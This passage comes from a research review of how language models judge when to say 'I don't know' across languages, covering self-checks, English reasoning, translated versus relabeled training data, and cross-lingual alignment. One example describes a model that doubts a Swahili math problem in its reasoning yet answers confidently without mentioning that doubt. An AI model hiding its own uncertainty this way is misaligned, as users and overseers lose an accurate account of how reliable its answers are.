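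| GPT-4o, M-MMLU | 0.660 | 0.644 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4o, M-Hellaswag | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.716 |
| ChatGPT, M-MMLU | 0.471 | 0.504 | 0.555 |
| ChatGPT, M-Hellaswag | 0.503 | 0.440 | 0.534 |
| Aya-13B, M-MMLU | 0.561 | 0.507 | 0.561 |
| Aya-13B, M-Hellaswag | 0.556 | 0.586 | 0.632 |

Voting across several languages did better than the original method in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. However, ChatGPT scored higher in these languages when it stated its confidence and abstained below a threshold (0.596 on M-MMLU and 0.603 on M-Hellaswag) than it did with voting.

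The comments seem useful, since GPT-4o's average over all eight languages tested on M-MMLU fell from 0.738 to 0.685 when the decision was based only on the three direct verdicts. Using related languages also helped. On M-Hellaswag, replacing them with random ones lowered the average by 2 to 4 points for each of the three models.

Sun and colleagues count ten model calls per question, twice as many as for the original method. Those ten calls produce the answer and the nine comments, so the total would be 13 if each of the three direct verdicts needs its own call. A developer could skip the verdicts because they don't affect the outcome. The researchers also used 100 held-out questions to choose the related languages for each language, so the method still needs some graded questions in Telugu.

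### The language of the checking instruction

In a self-check, the question, the answer, the comments and the request for a verdict can all be in different languages. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, varied three of these separately. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, and the researchers requested answers in each of the same six languages. Each model then judged its own answers under instructions in all six. It wrote no comments. The researchers compared the scores (logits) it gave to "True" and "False" as the next word:

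confidence = σ(score of "True" − score of "False")

Because the answers stayed the same, any change in confidence came from the language of the checking instruction alone.

The instruction language had little effect on how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Average ranking scores differed by at most 2 points. Calibration error differed by up to 4 points, and on all three sets of questions it was lowest with French instructions and highest with Korean or Chinese ones. The average error was between 27% and 37%, so the confidence was not trustworthy as a probability in any instruction language.

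A small average change can hide large changes on single questions. One correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 when the instructions were in English or French, and less than 0.001 when they were in Chinese or Hindi. A system with a fixed confidence threshold would have given the answer in the first case and withheld it in the second.

Ranking improved by 2 to 3 points on the two sets of free-text questions when the answer was in the same language as the checking instruction, and by about as much when the answer was in the same language as the question. Neither match improved calibration. A developer who checks Hindi answers with an English instruction therefore loses a little ranking accuracy, but would still need a separate Hindi threshold after switching to a Hindi instruction.

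The study also shows that grading can distort such comparisons. On multiple-choice questions, grading by the chosen option gave an accuracy gap of 19.8 points between English and Hindi. An automatic judge accepted so many wrong answers that it found a gap of only 3.8 points. The larger figure is probably too high, because native or fluent speakers found serious translation defects in 38 of the 144 question versions they checked. Only 61% of the model answers that people reviewed used the requested language.

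A self-check in a low-resource language may also be too lenient. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that models used as evaluators gave the same content higher scores in lower-resource languages. That would fit the earlier tests, where Aya approved almost all of its own answers in low-resource languages when asked to judge them directly. With comments in several languages, Aya was instead too strict and declined most questions.

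### Reasoning in English

Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, tested the simpler option of leaving the question in the user's language and having the model reason in English. They compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty across 22 languages, using two human-curated sets of multiple-choice questions. The models wrote out their reasoning at length.

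Reasoning in English substantially improved the models' uncertainty estimates for questions in low-resource languages and closed the gap with high-resource ones. Alfarano and colleagues infer that the models mostly understand these questions but are weak at generating text in those languages. Methods based on token probabilities estimated uncertainty best for smaller models, while a model's own stated confidence worked best for larger ones.

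Evidence in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) points to comprehension instead. Mitra and Agrawal gave two small models multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English or in both. The instructions were always in English, and the models chose an option without reasoning first. The table shows accuracy and then calibration error, in percent, for Urdu and Yoruba, the two languages they class as low-resource.

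| Model and dataset | Original language | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Belebele | 46.0 / 9.4 | 85.4 / 6.5 | 81.7 / 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Belebele | 44.6 / 12.4 | 44.3 / 12.8 | 44.3 / 14.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU-ProX-Lite | 28.6 / 12.8 | 35.9 / 18.2 | 44.6 / 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX-Lite | 23.5 / 10.0 | 29.4 / 13.1 | 33.7 / 13.5 |

Qwen's jump on Belebele is hard to explain unless it had failed to understand the passages in Urdu and Yoruba. On the knowledge questions in MMLU-ProX-Lite, English or bilingual text made both models more accurate but worse calibrated. A developer who translated the questions and kept the old confidence threshold could get more right answers but still misjudge which answers to trust.

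Llama's Belebele scores with English text are puzzling because they averaged 81.8% for the high-resource group but 44.3% for Urdu and Yoruba. The fully English version of a question should be the same whichever language it replaces. The averages may include questions that were only partly in English. Either way, this result is weak evidence that English doesn't help Llama.

### Whether the findings conflict

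The studies seem to disagree mostly because they changed different things. Yeom and colleagues changed one short instruction and measured a single word of the output, so their small effects are weak evidence about what happens when a model writes several paragraphs. Alfarano and colleagues changed the language of the reasoning before the answer. Comments come after the answer and can only lead the model to withdraw it.

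The closest comparison is between English comments and comments in the question's own language. Feng and colleagues found that English comments worked better in three of the four low-resource comparisons, though by only 0.4 points for GPT-4 on M-MMLU. Sun and colleagues found that on M-Hellaswag, English comments raised ChatGPT's average from 0.508 to 0.588 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.749 to 0.723. English therefore often works better than the question's own language, as the reasoning study would suggest, but not with every model. The advantage of related languages is also compatible with that study, because using several languages gives the model several partly independent chances to spot an error, while a single chain of English reasoning gives it one.

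The disagreement about comprehension is more substantial. Some of it may come from the test format. A model that reasons in English can begin by translating the question and notice when the result makes no sense, whereas Mitra and Agrawal made their models answer immediately. Their models were also small. Comprehension can be "largely intact" across many questions and still fail completely on some of them, and in some languages.

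Those failures can undermine abstention, because a model that misreads a question can confidently answer the wrong one. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model working on a mathematics problem in Swahili. In its reasoning, the model expressed doubt about the problem's wording, then multiplied 3 by 12 instead of 3 by 7. Its final response gave the solution confidently and didn't mention the doubt. English reasoning would help a system abstain here only if the system used the doubt in the reasoning and not just the tone of the final response.

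Reasoning in English may let the model correctly answer questions that a check on a finished answer could only lead it to decline. In the example of 100 questions, the model can answer 30 in English but not in Telugu. A perfect self-check would decline all 30, while a model that reasoned in English might answer many of them correctly in Telugu.

That benefit probably shrinks for questions tied to a particular culture. *MlingConf* (2024) found that models' confidence on such questions was more reliable when the prompt was in the related language. In tests by Yeom and colleagues on such questions, models got 61% right when both the question and the answer were in the related language, and 49% when neither was. The advantage ranged from about 25 points for French topics to almost nothing for Hindi ones, where the models' weaker general ability in Hindi offset the benefit of using it.

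## Adding other languages to the training data

If a model trained in English to say "I don't know" keeps guessing in Tamil, a developer can add Tamil examples to its training data. The cheapest way to get them is to translate the English dataset and keep its labels. This works for harmful requests, but the labels in an abstention dataset record which questions a particular model can answer in English, and it may not be able to answer the same ones in Tamil.

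### Why translated labels go wrong

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 questions. The model can answer 700 of them in English and 400 in Tamil, including 350 that it can answer in both.

| Where the model knows the answer | Questions | Translated label | Right label in Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages | 350 | Answer | Answer |
| English only | 350 | Answer | Decline |
| Tamil only | 50 | Decline | Answer |
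| Neither language | 250 | Decline | Decline |

The translated labels are wrong for 400 questions, or 40%. They teach the model to answer 350 questions that it would get wrong in Tamil and to decline 50 that it would get right.

A model that learned these labels perfectly would answer 700 Tamil questions and get half of them wrong. Its abstain accuracy would be 0.60, the same as if it declined every question. A developer could still mistake this for success, because a model that never declined would score only 0.40.

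More overlap between what the model knows in English and in Tamil would reduce the errors, but 300 labels would still be wrong even if the model knew in English everything it knew in Tamil. Translated labels do the least damage in languages like German, where the gap in knowledge is usually smaller, but those languages also have the least need for the extra data.

Translating a finished R-Tuning dataset keeps its refusals but skips the step that finds which questions the model gets wrong.

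Some wrong labels might become right during training. If the target text contains the correct answer in Tamil, the model could learn to give it, perhaps easily, since it can already give the answer in English. But it could also learn to answer confidently when it hasn't learned the answer, which R-Tuning was meant to prevent.

### Labeling again in each language

The alternative is to have the model answer every question in Tamil, grade the answers and assign new labels. The 400 questions whose labels differ between the languages are then the most useful part of the data. A model that has learned only which questions look hard can't fit them, because the same question should get an answer in one language and "I don't know" in the other.

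But a model trained on relabeled data could take a different shortcut. In the example, 60% of the Tamil labels are refusals, compared with 30% of the English ones, so the model could simply learn to decline more often in Tamil. That would raise its abstain accuracy without making it better at judging which questions it can answer.

Relabeling also takes more work than translation. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 English questions, or 80,000 answers, and doing the same in 12 languages would take 960,000. Generating them requires only computing time, but grading them requires reference answers that cover, for example, the different ways of writing a name in Tamil. Even so, a mediocre grader would produce far fewer wrong labels than translation. If it rejected a fifth of the right Tamil answers, 80 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong instead of 400.

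The labels also go out of date, so a developer has to redo them for each new model and after any training that changes which questions the model can answer correctly in Tamil.

### SeaLLMs 3 and invented things

Translated labels are safe for questions about things that don't exist, since no model can know the answer in any language. In *SeaLLMs 3*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2024) used such questions to train a family of models for 12 languages, including Thai, Khmer, Lao and Tamil. They started from Qwen2 and strengthened small groups of neurons tied to individual Southeast Asian languages. They then fine-tuned the models on instructions in a balanced mix of languages, because relying heavily on English had hurt performance in early trials. The mix included refusals of questions beyond the model's knowledge, such as those about invented entities. They do not report how many refusals there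 were or in which languages.

The test was SeaRefuse, which Xiao and colleagues later used for their probes. Half of its questions are about invented entities, and the rest have real answers. The F1 score combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of questions about invented entities that the model refused to answer. The table gives scores by language on the larger part of the test, where GPT-4o wrote the unanswerable questions, and the average score on a smaller part that linguists edited.

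| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Thai | Indonesian | Average | Average, edited part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 15.6 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 35.8 | 52.9 | 46.4 | 55.9 | 50.9 | 57.6 |
| SeaLLMs 3 7B Chat | 71.1 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 81.7 |
| Declining everything | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

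The last row follows from the definition of F1. A model that declined every question would catch all the invented entities and be right in half of its refusals, for a score of 66.7. SeaLLMs 3 beats that score by a wide margin on the edited part, but on the larger part it does so by only 4 points and falls below it in Thai. A score below 66.7 doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment, since a model that never wrongly declined but caught only 45% of the invented entities would score 62. F1 alone can't distinguish a cautious model from a discerning one, and the paper doesn't separately report the share of invented entities caught and the share of refusals that were right.

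Llama declined well in English but, by Zhang and colleagues' measure, almost never in the other four languages. This could mean that the training didn't transfer, but it could also reflect how they detected refusals, which was by searching for key phrases from a separate list for each language. If Llama declined Chinese questions in English, a search for Chinese phrases would have missed those refusals. A score of exactly zero makes that explanation plausible, although a model that invented answers would get the same score.

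SeaLLMs 3 differs from Qwen2 7B Instruct in much more than its refusal data, and the developers did not test a version without that data. However, the largest of the five gains was in Chinese, which the developers had left out of the neuron training to protect Qwen2's existing ability. The fine-tuning data is therefore more likely than the neuron training to have caused the gain, at least in Chinese.

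The test covers five of the 12 languages and leaves out Khmer, Lao and Tamil. It also uses the same kind of question as the refusal training, and an unfamiliar name in these questions gives the model an easy cue to refuse.

### Translating questions without answering them

Xiao and colleagues tried training without labels. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to translate questions, for example from Khmer to English. The questions came from the English part of SeaRefuse. GPT-4o translated them, and linguists checked the translations. The models never saw an answer or any indication of which questions were answerable.

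After Khmer-to-English training, probes on Qwen2.5-7B became 2.3 points more accurate on average at detecting false premises, reaching 88% at the best layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by more than 10 points in the upper layers, near the output, after training from Khmer to Thai or from Lao to English. Probes had transferred poorly in those layers before.

On SeaRefuse itself, the effects were mostly tiny:

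| Language | Before (%) | After (%) | Change, in points | Change, in questions (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.25 | 97.67 | +0.42 | 5 |
| Indonesian | 95.83 | 95.92 | +0.09 | 1 |
| Thai | 93.25 | 93.33 | +0.08 | 1 |
| Vietnamese | 95.45 | 95.20 | −0.25 | −3 |
| Chinese | 93.58 | 95.92 | +2.34 | 28 |

Only the change in Chinese is too large to dismiss as noise, and Chinese was not in the training data. Xiao and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safety mechanisms linked to the model's strongest languages. They compare this to a self-defense reflex, but the explanation is speculative. Translation practice of any kind might bring a model's languages closer together, and Chinese is one of the languages Qwen models handle best.

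These figures all measure how well a probe can read the model's activations, not how often the model refuses. A clearer internal signal may not lead to more refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in lower-resource languages even though a probe could still distinguish them from harmless ones. Adding the harmfulness direction from high-resource languages to Qwen2.5-7B's activations restored refusals, but it had to be added more strongly for lower-resource languages. If abstention works the same way, the model has the signal in Khmer, but the signal isn't linked strongly enough to refusal. Examples of refusals in Khmer would train that link directly, whereas translation practice doesn't.

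### Choosing a few languages for truthfulness

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*, also used translation, but of factual text and into the other languages. Their method, FaMSS, chooses its training languages as follows:

1. Run the model on the same sentences in nine languages and measure how far apart the languages' activations are at each layer. Keep the layer where they are closest, which is layer 14 in Gemma-7B.
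2. Group the languages by their distances at that layer.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each language and measure how much closer this brings all the languages to English.
4. Take the language with the largest effect from each group.

The quantity in the third step, the transfer contribution of language l, is

TC_l = Σ_m [ D(English, m) − D_l(English, m) ]

where D is the distance between two languages before training, D_l is the distance after training on l, and the sum runs over all the languages m. A language can help itself and hurt others. Translating into French brought French closer to English but pushed Chinese further away.

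The procedure selected German, Chinese and Arabic. The final training set had about 15,000 factual Wikipedia passages to translate from English into those languages, 3,000 ordinary sentences to translate, and 1,900 English passages to help preserve the model's existing knowledge.

Liu and colleagues tested the models on TruthfulQA in all nine languages and counted the replies that were both true and informative. The average share of such replies rose from 31.5% to 37.4% for Llama 3 8B, from 28.5% to 31.0% for Mistral 7B and from 22.2% to 31.9% for Gemma-7B.

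The source of those gains matters for abstention because TruthfulQA counts uninformative replies as true. The share of Gemma's replies that were uninformative fell from 57% before training to 44% afterward. The next table compares the replies that were true and informative with those that were false.

| Gemma-7B | True and informative, before (%) | After (%) | False, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
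| German (trained) | 19.7 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| Chinese (trained) | 27.8 | 41.7 | 28.8 | 35.3 |
| Arabic (trained) | 19.7 | 25.2 | 22.3 | 20.8 |
| Japanese | 34.6 | 40.1 | 30.1 | 39.3 |
| Thai | 15.8 | 19.7 | 23.1 | 31.3 |
| Average of nine languages | 22.2 | 31.9 | 21.1 | 24.2 |

In German, Gemma replaced empty replies with true ones. In Japanese and Thai, which were not in the training, it gained more false replies than true ones. The automatic judge was less reliable in Thai, where it assessed truth correctly 87% of the time, but the pattern was the same in Japanese, where it was right 93% of the time. FaMSS made Gemma answer more often in every language, but in some languages it often lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. A developer who wants a model to say "I don't know" in Thai would consider this a worse result.

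Liu and colleagues also found that training on three languages worked better than training on eight. With Gemma, the average was 31.9% for the selected three and 26.3% for all eight, a gap they attribute to interference between languages. The gap varied widely by language. German scored 45.9% with three languages and 26.6% with eight, while Chinese, Japanese and Thai hardly changed. Because the measure rewards a model for committing to an answer, these results are of little use in deciding how many languages abstention training should include.

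### Training on agreement between languages

In the example of 1,000 questions, relabeling changes the labels to fit what the model knows in Tamil. One could instead try to change what the model knows in Tamil to fit the labels. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, do this by training a model on its own majority answers:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question three times in each of several languages, explaining its reasoning.
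2. The most common answer across all the languages becomes the preferred one.
3. Each reply with a different answer becomes a rejected one. The preferred reply is paired with it in the same language, with translation if necessary.
4. The model trains on the pairs with DPO.

Suppose the model names Jane Austen three times in English and three times in French, but in Tamil it names Brontë twice and Austen once. Austen wins by seven votes to two, so the model learns to prefer a Tamil explanation ending in "Austen" to the two it wrote ending in "Brontë", without anyone having to supply the right answer.

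On commonsense questions, Llama 3 8B improved from 73.1% to 74.1% in English and from 55.9% to 60.4% on average in five other languages. Mistral 7B improved by about 8 points in English and in the other languages. The gap between English and the other languages narrowed from 17 points to 14 for Llama and stayed at about 12 for Mistral. If the results in Tamil were similar, the model would still need to say "I don't know" in Tamil to most of the 350 questions that it could answer only in English before the training.

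Wang and colleagues report that languages not used in the training also benefited. Adding French and then Chinese to English training raised Llama's scores in Italian, German and Japanese. But its final Japanese score, 44.0%, is below the 49.2% the paper gives for the model before any training. The paper's tables also contain conflicting Chinese scores for Llama, so these comparisons are uncertain.

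CALM has no option to decline, so every question gets a preferred answer, even if the model was guessing in all the languages and the majority is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that keeping only pairs with a correct preferred answer worked no better, and suggest that even wrong majority answers tend to show a better understanding of the question. That may hold for accuracy, but rewarding a wrong answer because it is the most common could make the model more confident on questions it should decline.

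A developer could instead use the votes to label a question as unknown when no answer wins clearly, and then prefer a refusal in every language. But a pooled vote again gives each question one label for all languages. Austen's seven votes out of nine would label the question as known even in Tamil, where the model was wrong in two of its three attempts.

### How little data might be enough

Two 2024 studies, by Shaham et al. and Kew et al., found that training on a few languages, or on a few dozen examples in other languages, could be enough for a model to follow instructions in many more. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes this generalization as modest. The 2024 models are now old, but the finding raises the question of whether adding 40 Tamil refusals to an English abstention dataset would be enough.

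Forty examples might well fix the wording. A model that declines in English when asked in Tamil needs to learn one short sentence, "எனக்குத் தெரியாது" ("I don't know"), and when to use it instead of the English one. Learning to follow instructions is similar, because the main lesson, to reply helpfully in the user's language, is the same for every request. The safety results also suggest this. After English-only training, Krasnodębska and colleagues' smaller model refused harmful requests in all 12 languages but often replied in the wrong language.

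Forty examples are too few to set the threshold accurately. If the model should decline 60% of Tamil questions, the share of refusals in a random sample of 40 has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Du and colleagues used 200 labeled questions per language to set a threshold outside the model, which is easier than teaching the model to apply one.

If the model's internal signal fails in Tamil, a small amount of Tamil training data is unlikely to fix it. Of 40 random questions from the earlier example, the model would know about 14 only in English and two only in Tamil. Only these 16 show the model that the right response depends on the language, and labels translated from English would be wrong in Tamil for all of them. A developer with a small budget would do better to relabel a larger pool in Tamil and choose questions whose labels differ between the two languages.

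### Reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels, so it can correctly discourage refusing a question in one language and encourage refusing the same question in another. Suppose a developer uses Wei and colleagues' rewards (1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal, −1 for a wrong answer), and the model writes eight replies in each language to a question whose answer it knows only in English. In English, it gives seven right answers and one refusal. The average reward is 0.875, so the refusal scores below average and becomes less likely. In Tamil, it gives one right answer, six wrong ones and one refusal. The average is −0.625, so the refusal scores above average and becomes more likely.

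No one appears to have published this experiment for abstention across languages, but there is evidence from reasoning tasks. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics in one language at a time, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on grade-school math problems.

| Training | English (%) | Bengali (%) | Swahili (%) | Average of ten languages (%) |
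|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 31.8 |
| Supervised, English | 64.7 | 26.2 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Reinforcement, English | 85.8 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 62.7 |
| Supervised, German | 63.9 | 28.8 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| Reinforcement, German | 91.0 | 63.3 | 15.9 | 71.5 |

Reinforcement learning in English transferred far better than supervised fine-tuning in English, and the same was true of a second small model. Reinforcement learning in German worked better still, even on English problems. Neither method helped much in Swahili, which suggests that rewards can't make up for a model's poor knowledge of a language.

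Some of the advantage may come from the form of the replies. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the model scored 9.8% after supervised training in English, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Mathematics also has the same right answers in every language, so a strategy learned in German applies directly in Bengali, unlike a decision to decline.

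Huang and colleagues suggest that the transfer occurs partly because the model often reasons in a language other than that of the question. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports an almost complete switch to English when Llama 3.2 3B was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in Ukrainian. Accuracy rose from 54% to 71%, while the share of Ukrainian words in the model's written solutions fell from 83% to 0.3%. The model switched because English solutions were correct more often and so earned more reward. An extra reward for staying in Ukrainian almost completely prevented the switch, but accuracy improved less.

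For abstention, switching to English might help the model recall facts it knows only in English. But if the grader accepts an English "I don't know", training won't favor the Tamil equivalent. The reward would have to depend on the language of the final reply, though perhaps not on the language of the reasoning.

### What pulling languages together can erase

Most of these methods try to make a model behave more alike in different languages, which is a mistake when the right response depends on where the user lives. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the example of someone asking for the emergency number. A model that treats all languages alike may tell everyone to call 911.

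They applied four language-alignment methods to Gemma 3 12B and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They used Global MMLU to measure knowledge that should be the same everywhere, and BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, to measure local knowledge. They removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the questions, so the language was the only clue to the place.

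All four methods raised the average score on shared knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and lowered it on local knowledge. A preference method that trains the model to reply in the language of the question had the largest loss on local knowledge, 3.4 points, and gained 1.9 points on shared knowledge. At those rates, it would lose more right answers than it gained only if over 36% of users' questions were local. This comparison counts all errors equally, although a wrong emergency number can do far more harm than a wrong answer about a novelist.

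The models also became more likely to choose an answer associated with the United States or Britain when one was available. Some of the local knowledge was still there. Shifting one aligned model's activations toward local context raised its local score from 46.9% to 48.1% and barely affected shared knowledge. Han and colleagues could not recover all of the loss in the more strongly aligned models.

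The test may overstate the harm, because a user's language doesn't reliably show where they live. A Spanish speaker may live in Mexico, but the test counted only the answer for Spain as correct. Tamil speakers live in India, Sri Lanka, Singapore and elsewhere, so the best reply to a Tamil question about the emergency number may be to ask which country the user is in. An abstention dataset translated from English would more likely teach the model to answer without asking.

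Translated labels also cause the opposite error, false abstention, by teaching the model to decline the 50 questions it can answer only in Tamil. Many of these are probably about local food, films and customs. CALM's vote could do worse, since three right answers in Tamil would be outvoted by six matching wrong ones in English and French, and the model would then learn to reject its correct answer. Wang and colleagues intend their method only for questions whose answers don't depend on culture, so a developer would first have to separate those from the rest.

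This objection applies less to labels made separately in each language, because they preserve differences between languages. Of Han and colleagues' four methods, ordinary fine-tuning on instructions in several languages is the closest to this approach, and it also did the least damage to local knowledge. But relabeling can protect only the knowledge that the questions cover, and translated English trivia contains little about life in Tamil Nadu. Tamil speakers would have to write some of the questions, much as native speakers wrote seed questions for the general training data of SeaLLMs 3.
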